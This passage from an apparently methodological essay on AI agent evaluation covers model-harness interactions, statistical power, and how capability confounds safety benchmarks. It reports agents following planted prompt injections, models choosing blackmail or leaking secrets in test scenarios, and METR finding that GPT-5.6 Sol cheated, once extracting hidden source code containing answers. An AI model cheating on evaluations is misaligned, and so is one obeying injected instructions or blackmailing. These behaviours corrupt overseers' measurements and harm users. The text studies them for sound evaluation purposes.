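| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When the harness made the decisions, all seven models submitted identical records. An evaluator who used only that harness would find no difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o-mini, even with more runs. Moving the decisions into the harness adds nothing for the four strongest models, 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 1 point for each of the two weakest. The policy's effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and in this case weaker models benefit more, as expected.

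The weak models could have scored zero without making bad decisions, because an agent in the second harness also has to write out the whole cleaned set of records, which is mostly clerical work. GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything. To separate the decisions from the clerical work, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built a third harness in which the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. No model skipped in 120 runs, so the experiment could not show whether choosing well would have made a difference.

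### Whether several agents do better than one

A developer can also have several agents work on a task together. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of coordination and the strength of the model while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. It tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five ways of organising the agents and three model families.

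The best predictor of whether coordination would help was how well a single agent already did on the task. Once a single agent's performance passed a certain threshold, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. Kim and colleagues validated this threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted for 94% of configurations whether coordination would help.

Ceilings and regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if coordination had the same value for every model. A ceiling can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so cases where coordination clearly lowers the score are stronger evidence that coordination stops helping as models become more capable.

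The threshold also predicts the direction of an effect better than the fitted formula predicts its size. In cross-validation, which tests a formula on data left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 37% of the variance. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

Which policy helps a model can depend on why the model fails, as well as on how strong it is. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models played a game in which sharing information cost nothing and raised the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why groups did badly, the researchers automated one side of the communication. Some models lacked the skill to coordinate, and an explicit procedure roughly doubled their performance. Several capable models withheld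 information even though they gained nothing by it, and a small reward for sharing helped models that failed to cooperate. Sorting the models by general capability would have mixed these two causes of failure, and an average over all eight would have understated how much each remedy can help the models that need it.

### Can model and harness be separated at all?

If the effect of a harness depends on the model, we might doubt that either has an effect of its own. Nadgir and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion from a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench. They tested three models in three harnesses each, including these combinations:

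| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| The model developer's own harness | 92.3% | 94.9% to 97.4% |

Moving from OpenCode to CORE-Agent raised Opus's score by 18 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 33, an interaction of 51 points. GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort in OpenCode and medium effort in CORE-Agent, but this explains little of its fall, because the two effort levels differed by only 2.5 points in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness.

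The agents' logs show how such an interaction can arise. In one task, CORE-Agent had left the links to the data broken. Opus found the right folder and repaired the links. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. CORE-Agent also led models to read answers off charts more often than the developers' own harnesses did. This worked well when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code.

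A harness change can alter which tasks a model solves even when its average score stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but each harness had six tasks that the model solved only there. Some of these differences must be chance, since the model attempted each task only once in each harness. Its reasoning settings also differed between the two harnesses.

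The argument for inseparability is then:

1. A model produces a score only in some harness.
2. The harness limits which ways of solving a task are open to the model, and the model determines how well each of them works.
3. So the contribution of each depends on the other, and no part of the score belongs to the model alone or the harness alone.

The company's review instruction shows the problem in numbers. The strong model with review fixes 77 bugs and the weak one without it fixes 60. We can divide this 17-point gap in two ways:

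$$17 = \underbrace{12}_{\text{model, without review}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{review, strong model}} = \underbrace{20}_{\text{model, with review}} + \underbrace{(-3)}_{\text{review, weak model}}.$$

The model accounts for 12 points in one division and 20 in the other, and the scores give no reason to prefer either. Averaging the two divisions gives 16 points for the model and 1 for the review. Averaging is a consistent rule, but neither average is the effect of a change the company could make.

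The argument is sound, but we can still measure the effect of changing the model or the policy while the other stays fixed, even when the two interact. Similarly, we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width and how much to its height, but we can say how much area another centimetre of width would add at a given height. Each of the four terms above is the difference between two measured scores, and gives the effect of one such change. If the company already uses the strong model, review adds 5 fixes. If it has decided to use review, replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 20. These are *conditional effects*, because each holds for a stated model or harness.

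In practice, some of the combinations needed may be missing. Nadgir and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, and never the reverse. The developers'-harness row in the table therefore compares complete agents and doesn't show how the models differ in either harness.

Evaluators also learn little about any single policy when they change a whole harness and find that the effect depends on the model. In the CORE-Bench logs, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that wrote their own instead succeeded 68% of the time. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models may do badly in CORE-Agent because they rewrite too readily, or they may rewrite mostly when the original code is hard to repair. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which makes task difficulty a less likely explanation. To measure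 the policy itself, an evaluator could add an instruction to try repairing the code before rewriting it, then compare each model's results with and without that instruction.

Conditional effects are less useful for predicting how a policy will affect an untested model. How far they carry over depends on the size of the interaction, which varies widely. Ge and colleagues could predict results for many new pairings of model and harness by adding the model's and the harness's contributions, but the same method would have failed badly for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent. If a policy has helped some models and harmed others, a developer has to test it again when adopting a new model.

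## Comparing safety behaviour across models of different strength

Refusing harmful requests is also a policy, and its measured effect depends on the model. Safety tests usually count how often an agent does the damage requested by a malicious user or by instructions on a malicious web page. This count doesn't distinguish between an agent that declined to act, which reflects policy, and one that tried and failed, which reflects capability.

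The rate of harm is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose a weak model attempts 60% of harmful tasks and completes 20% of its attempts, so it does harm in 12% of cases. A strong model attempts 20% and completes 90% of those, so it does harm in 18% of cases. The weak model looks safer by the rate of completed harm, although it attempts three times as many harmful tasks.

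The rates of 12% and 18% may be what matters to a company deploying one of these two models today, but they are a poor guide to what happens after an upgrade. If the weak model's successor attempts harm as often but completes 90% of its attempts, it will do harm in 54% of cases. The strong model's rate can't rise above 20% unless it attempts harm more often. Readers can calculate this if the evaluator reports both the attempt rate and the completion rate.

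### Refusals and completed harm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures both how much of a harmful task an agent completes and whether it refuses. The benchmark has 110 plainly malicious scenarios, such as ordering a fake passport, and varies their wording and hints to produce 440 tasks. The agent works with simulated tools, and its harm score is the share of the grading criteria it meets, so a partly completed task earns partial credit. A language model separately flags refusals. Each task also has a harmless version that requires similar skills, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

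| Model | Harm score | Refused | Harm score when not refused | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 93.9% | 40.6% | 42.7% |

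These models are all at least two years old, but they illustrate the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini have almost the same harm score, although GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost none. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't score higher for harm because it was worse at carrying out the tasks. For example, it often invented inputs for its tools and failed to recover from the resulting errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more often than Gemini 1.0 Pro but did twice as much harm.

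*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, including GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72.2% of episodes at low effort, 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high, and never refused at any setting. The paper concludes that more capable agents are more likely to carry out a harmful task. That is probably right, but some of the attacks hid instructions in emails or software updates, which an agent can ignore without refusing. Part of the rise could therefore come from the agent attempting more harmful tasks, rather than completing more of those it attempted. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 35 or 36 episodes per setting.

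### What counts as an attempt

The product formula is exact only if no harm can occur without an attempt, so its accuracy depends on how the evaluator defines an attempt. Counting every run without a refusal as an attempt is convenient but inaccurate. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe GPT-4o writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it, which is neither a clear refusal nor an attempt. Conversely, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm marks a run as refused if the agent refuses at any point, even after using several tools.

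Defining an attempt as a tool call causes a different error. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. A model could also answer harmfully from memory, so the full formula needs another term:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call}).$$

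Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests. Counting only harm that followed a fetch, it was easily the safest of the seven models, at 7.8% against 30.4% for the next best. But it also gave harmful answers to most of the other requests without fetching anything, which brought its total harm rate to 67.2%, the third worst. Llama-3.2-3B fetched the page for 64.2% of requests, never answered harmfully without fetching it, and had the lowest total, at 32.8%.

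Nawal and colleagues also asked each model to summarise the same pages. Mistral-7B fetched 95.3% of them for this task, so it could clearly use the tool. An agent's written response also can't replace a record of its calls, because 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal.

Another option is to have a judge read each run and decide whether the agent pursued the harmful goal. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that operate a computer and come across malicious instructions planted in a web page, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The attempt rate reached 92.5% and exceeded the success rate for every agent. Many attacks therefore failed because the agent tried to carry them out but was unable to, rather than because it resisted.

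### Success given an attempt is a selected comparison

Reporting both factors does not fully separate policy from capability. Each model selects which tasks to attempt, so their success rates cover different tasks. The same thing happened when the software company's cautious agent selected which bugs to submit.

If two equally capable models would each complete 90% of simple harmful tasks and 30% of complex ones, their success rates on attempted tasks could still differ by 30 points solely because one refuses more. On a test with equal numbers of simple and complex tasks, a model that attempts everything would succeed in 60% of its attempts, while one that refuses the complex tasks would succeed in 90%.

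AgentHarm's results show how unstable a model's score can be when it is measured only on the tasks the model does not refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 264 public tasks and 132 private ones. It refused all but 39 tasks in one set and 35 in the other, and on those tasks it scored 91.0% in the public set and only 37.4% in the private set. A *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to overcome refusals, cut its refusal rate to about 16% on both sets, and its scores were then 81.9% and 80.7%. The two sets are evidently about equally hard for this model, and the earlier gap came from the small number of tasks scored.

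Forcing attempts in this way makes the sets of tasks being compared more similar, much like instructing a model to answer every question. A jailbreak might also make a model's work worse, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.9% is almost the same as its 82.0% on the harmless public tasks.

Some benchmarks already restrict which runs count toward their safety rates. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, leaves out runs in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted instruction. This is reasonable, because an agent that never saw the attack did not resist it. But a weak agent's rate then covers only the tasks on which it reached the instruction. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports attack success among runs that also completed the ordinary task, and warns that one rate of 100% is based on three cases.

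Liao and colleagues handle navigation failures better by using scripted actions to take every agent directly to the page with the planted text, so all the agents face the same attacks. Some ability still matters, because an attack succeeds only if the agent can carry out the malicious instruction.

Liao and colleagues' results also suggest that stronger models do not always do more harm. When agents had to find the page themselves, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% of cases and against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. They attribute the lower rate to the newer model's defences against prompt injection.

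### The Safetywashing study

If failed attempts count as safe, weak models get better safety scores. Many safety benchmarks instead favour strong models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias across dozens of models. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The vector $PC_1$ contains the weights, and the capability score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among the 26 chat models.

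Finally, they calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It compares only the models' rankings on the two, and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | +0.82 |
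| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks on refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

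The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA rank chat models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability and training compute.

They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of moral conduct do not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. A benchmark with a strongly negative correlation also depends on capability. Scores on the biology part of WMDP correlate with capability even more strongly than ETHICS scores do, but negatively. Nobody could use them to present a more capable model as a safer one, but they still reveal little about policy. The weaker negative correlation for jailbreaks may also partly reflect models that accepted the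 harmful request but answered it badly.

A high correlation between capability and safety scores across models does not establish that capability causes the safety score. The developers who spend most on computing power may also spend most on safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if capability itself had no effect on safety.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful for studying a single model. The *Brier score*, for example, is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that gives 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right, so the gap comes entirely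 from accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair measure for comparing methods on one model. They still prefer benchmarks that are independent of capability by design, because once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers have tended to abandon norms such as holding the model constant. This argument is about researchers' habits, so it does not undermine a baseline-relative comparison that someone actually carries out.

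### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues studied chat models, mostly with question-and-answer tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for agents and tested whether one safety score could replace another when a developer chooses between models. They used up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers.

The R-Judge benchmark has a model read logs of other agents' work and label each as safe or unsafe. The other three benchmarks test the model's own actions. AgentHarm gives it harmful tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo put malicious instructions in the material it reads. 18 models completed R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, but only five completed AgentDojo.

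| Model | R-Judge: safe logs labelled safe | R-Judge: balanced accuracy | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks first of the 18 models on AgentHarm safety and last on recognising safe logs. It ranks first on safety partly because it is weak. AgentHarm safety is 1 minus the harm score, so a failed attempt at a crime counts as safe. Refusals also help explain the ranking, since the same model refused 93.9% of tasks in the original AgentHarm experiments. When the jailbreak cut its refusals in those experiments to 33.3%, its harm score was still only 27.5%, compared with 68.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same attack.

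Its InjecAgent score depends heavily on how invalid outputs are counted. Only 116 of its 300 outputs were in a valid format, and it resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. If all the invalid outputs count as successful attacks, its robustness falls to 12.3%. If they all count as safe, it rises to 73.7%. Wang and colleagues publish both limits, which is more honest than publishing a single rate and assuming that the invalid outputs resemble the valid ones.

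Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising safe logs. Early in the project, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which would suggest a trade-off between refusing harm and treating harmless behaviour fairly. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model figure also depends heavily on which models are included, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models were left out at a time.

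### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is $F_1$, which combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe logs that the model catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading the log. It catches every unsafe log, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals $\pi$, the share of logs that are unsafe. Substituting these values gives

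$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 logs are unsafe, so $\pi$ is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. In signal detection terms, the program has an extreme criterion and no sensitivity, yet it outscored five of the 21 models with usable results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent.

Real models can come close to always answering "unsafe". Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96% of the safe logs unsafe, and its published rates imply an $F_1$ of about 0.70. o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe logs, but its $F_1$ is almost the same, at 0.702. Balanced accuracy separates the two models easily, with 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for o3-mini. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.5.

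A constant policy of refusing every request would earn a perfect AgentHarm safety score of 1. Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest score of the 18 models, 0.81, and it also refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. Across 17 models, however, AgentHarm safety had almost no relation to needless refusals. Readers could not have learned this from the safety score alone, but an evaluator can easily rule out the problem by publishing results on harmless tasks alongside it. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, includes safe tasks for comparison and also counts refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models.

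### What adjusting for MMLU and GPQA can show

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove capability statistically. Their measure of it averages standardised scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They replaced every score with the model's rank and fitted a straight line that predicts a model's safety rank from its capability rank. The *residual* is the part that the line misses:

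$$e_i = R(s_i) - [\hat a + \hat b\,R(k_i)],$$

where $R(s_i)$ is the model's safety rank and $R(k_i)$ its capability rank. If the line predicts 8th place for a model that comes 3rd, its residual is five places. They did the same for a second outcome and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals. A positive result means that models which are safer than their knowledge predicts on one test tend to be so on the other.

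The clearest result was a correlation between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. After adjustment for exam knowledge, the correlation was +0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), so differences in exam knowledge don't explain the agreement between the two tests. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement isn't evidence of safety in a wider sense.

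Models with similar knowledge can also behave very differently. In fictional scenarios that gave a model a motive to blackmail someone or leak secrets, o3-mini avoided both in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although their capability scores were about equal.

The relation between knowledge and safety also varied by developer. Among Anthropic's five models and OpenAI's eight, the more knowledgeable ones tended to be safer in these scenarios, with correlations of +0.71 and +0.59. Among Mistral's four, the more knowledgeable a model was, the less safe it was, a correlation of −1.00. Across six developers, knowledge had a weak average correlation of −0.14 with safety in these scenarios and +0.26 with resistance to jailbreaks, but neither average describes a typical developer. The figures for individual developers are hardly more reliable. For example, four models in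 random order produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

The adjustment can't show that a remaining difference is due to policy. Neither exam requires a model to use tools, plan, or recover from errors, so a model can know a great deal of science and still fail to finish a harmful task. The adjustment leaves the effect of that failure in the residual, where it looks like safe behaviour. The adjustment may also remove too much, as adjusting for length can, if knowledge helps a model recognise harmful requests.

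After adjustment, none of the safety scores was clearly related to success on ordinary customer-service tasks. This is also weak evidence that no relation exists, because with this many models the study would reliably have detected only correlations above about 0.62.

AgentHarm's harmless twins are a more direct control because they test the same model on similar actions. If a model is equally good at both kinds of task, dividing its harm score by its score on the twins estimates how often it attempts the harmful ones. This gives 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 78% for GPT-4o mini, close to the 99% and 78% estimated from their refusals. For Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro it gives 19% and 24%, while the estimates from refusals are 25% and 22%. So it's unclear which Gemini model attempts more harmful tasks, but by either estimate 1.5 Pro is much better at completing the ones it attempts.

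### When conduct changes a capability score

Any adjustment for capability also needs a capability score that the model's behaviour has not distorted. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that it could not produce one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's capability score is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

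| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI reviewed the post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

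The same arithmetic applies to cheating as to harmful attempts. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its runs and passes half of the rest. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. We want the share of tasks it could have solved honestly, which lies between 35% and 65%. The 50% figure is right only if the model would also have solved half of the tasks where it cheated, but it may have cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

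METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore close the loopholes, explicitly forbid cheating, and run the same tasks again. The evaluator would have to retest the older models too, because some of their successes may have depended on the same loopholes.

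## How many tasks, runs and models a comparison needs

The measured effect of a policy varies by chance between runs and between sets of tasks. When the claim is about strong and weak models in general, the choice of models adds further variation. Extra data reduce only the kind of variation they sample, so a thousand more tasks can't make up for testing only two models.

### Separating the sources of variation

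In a *crossed design*, every model runs in every harness on every task, preferably several times. An evaluator can then estimate each source of variation by comparing a different set of results.

| Source of variation | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Model | Each model's average over all harnesses and tasks |
| Harness | Each harness's average over all models and tasks |
| Task | Each task's average over all models and harnesses |
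| Model with harness | What remains of each pair's average after allowing for its model and its harness |
| Model or harness with task | The same remainder, for pairs that include a task |
| Repeated run | Runs of one model in one harness on one task |

For the combination of model $m$ and harness $h$, the remainder is

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot},$$

where $v_{m,h}$ is the pair's average and a dot marks an index that has been averaged over. When the software company's strong model reviews its fixes, the remainder is $77 - 74.5 - 67 + 66.5 = 2$ points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, applied this formula to how often agents finish normally with a result that the verifier can grade. They found that the same pairing could do better than its model and harness averages predict on one benchmark and worse on another.

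The variance that each source contributes is its *variance component*. Averages differ a little by chance even when a source has no effect, so a careful estimate subtracts the variance expected from chance alone.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every combination of five open models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. They averaged the scores within each of four task groups and split the variation in those averages by source. On average across the four groups, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

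Chance accounts for part of these shares. The repeated runs supply 50 independent comparisons (two for each of the 25 pairs) and the interaction has 16, so run-to-run noise alone would give the interaction a share of about $18\% \times 16/50$, or 6%. Only about half of the interaction's 12% share is therefore evidence that harnesses suit some models better than others. The shares also varied between groups of tasks. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

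Much of the harness effect came from whether an agent delivered an answer at all. Wang and colleagues could measure this in two of the groups, for ten combinations of model and group. In eight of them, the harnesses' scores differed by 2 to 6 points on questions that every harness answered, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations.

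### The arithmetic of an interaction

Suppose two models each run with and without a policy, with 100 independent runs in each of the four cells, and succeed about half the time. The standard error of each cell's success rate is $\sqrt{0.25/100}$, or 5 percentage points. Because the variances of independent estimates add, the standard error is about 7 points for the policy's effect on one model and 10 points for the difference between its effects on the two models.

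| Quantity | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| One model's policy effect | $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} = 7.1$ |
| Policy effect averaged over both models | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.1^2} = 5$ |
| Difference between the two effects | $\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.1^2} = 10$ |

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many runs, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

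An experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting an average effect of 10 points therefore takes 196 runs per cell. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes 784 runs per cell, and one of 5 points takes 3,136 per cell, or more than 12,500 in total. FIRE's main contrast rested on 14 tasks and had an interval almost 40 points wide, so repeating that experiment with a second model could have detected only a very large interaction.

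Finding no significant interaction in a small experiment doesn't show that the policy works equally well for both models. With 100 runs per cell, the 95% interval for the interaction extends about 20 points on either side of the estimate. To claim that the difference is negligible, an evaluator can use an *equivalence test*, which involves setting a margin in advance and checking whether the whole interval lies inside it.

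*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether harnesses changed safety scores by less than a margin of 2 points. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks directly and through three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers. One harness let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. These two harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and both 90% intervals stayed within the margin.

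This equivalence holds only for the average over models. The critic changed individual models' scores by between −3.9 and +3.8 points. Detecting an effect in one model on one benchmark requires a larger effect or more questions. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 points from a score of 90%. With the same number of questions, the difference between two models' drops must be about 8 points to have the same chance of being detected.

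### What pairing by task changes

The figures for two models assume that every cell has its own tasks. If an evaluator runs the same tasks with and without the policy, the evidence for an effect comes from *discordant pairs*, the tasks that the agent passes in one condition and fails in the other. If a share $D$ of the $n$ tasks is discordant and the net effect is small, the standard error is about $\sqrt{D/n}$. If the two outcomes on each task were independent and each had a 50% chance of passing, half the tasks would be discordant on average, and the standard error for 100 tasks would be 7.1 points, as before. If only 20 of the 100 tasks are discordant, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, which would otherwise take two and a half times as many runs.

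The standard errors of the average effect and the interaction fall in proportion, to 3.2 and 6.3 points, provided that the policy changes unrelated tasks in the two models. The interaction then still needs four times the data. But a policy often affects the same tasks in both models. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two models' task-by-task changes. The multiple becomes

$$4 \times \frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

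which is about 2.7 when $r$ is 0.2 and 1 when $r$ is 0.6. Using one list of tasks for all models can therefore make an interaction much cheaper to detect.

Pairing cancels the difficulty of a task but not the luck of a run. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the policy's true effect from task to task, $w$ the average variance between repeated runs of the same task, and $k$ the number of runs per task in each condition. Then

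$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2w}{k}\right).$$

With $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and $w = 0.09$, running each of 100 tasks once gives a standard error of 4.7 points, and running each five times gives 2.8. Using the same number of runs to cover 500 different tasks once each gives 2.1. Unlimited repeats of the original 100 tasks can't reduce the standard error below 2. Repeats are most useful when suitable tasks are scarce or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the agent is.

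Some paired experiments can't show a significant improvement however well the policy works. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested rules for when an agent should replace its first answer. A rule that leaves correct answers alone can change the outcome only on tasks the agent first got wrong, so the number of initial errors limits the number of discordant pairs. If every discordant pair favours the policy, five pairs give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a significant result needs at least six. In one of Sethi's comparisons, the model had made only four errors that the rule could correct, too few for a significant improvement. Counting the baseline's errors before testing the rule would have revealed this.

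Sethi's results also show how easily noise can look like an effect. Across six rules tested on 60 arithmetic problems, only one problem showed a gain. The model gave different answers to identical requests for that problem, even at a temperature of zero, which should remove most randomness. The rules that checked the first answer never replaced it, so they couldn't have caused the gain.

### Models are a sample too

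Suppose a policy's true effect varies between models in the same tier with a standard deviation of 10 points. An evaluator tests one model from each of two tiers and uses the difference in the policy's effect on them to estimate the difference between the tiers. The choice of models alone gives this estimate a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14 points, however many tasks the models attempt. Testing four models per tier reduces it to $\sqrt{10^2/4 + 10^2/4}$, or about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between tiers, the evaluator would need about 16 models per tier, even if the effect on each model were measured without error.

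With one model per tier, as in three of HEAT-24's four tiers, the evaluator also cannot estimate that 10-point spread from the data, and so cannot tell a real difference between tiers from a peculiarity of one model. With four models per tier, the estimate is still rough, so the threshold for the observed difference rises from the usual two standard errors to about 2.4, or about 17 points.

Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent models. Small samples of models can also show patterns that disappear as the sample grows. For example, one correlation between two safety tests shrank from −0.64 to almost zero when the number of models rose from seven to eighteen.

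A claim about two named models doesn't have this problem, because their differences from other models are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The error bars have to match the claim. *When Agents Fail* calculated its error bars by drawing tasks at random 2,000 times, keeping all the runs on a task together, and recalculating every result each time. The resulting intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of models, so they support conclusions only about the models tested, not about open models in general.

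### Why more tasks do not always fix a leaderboard

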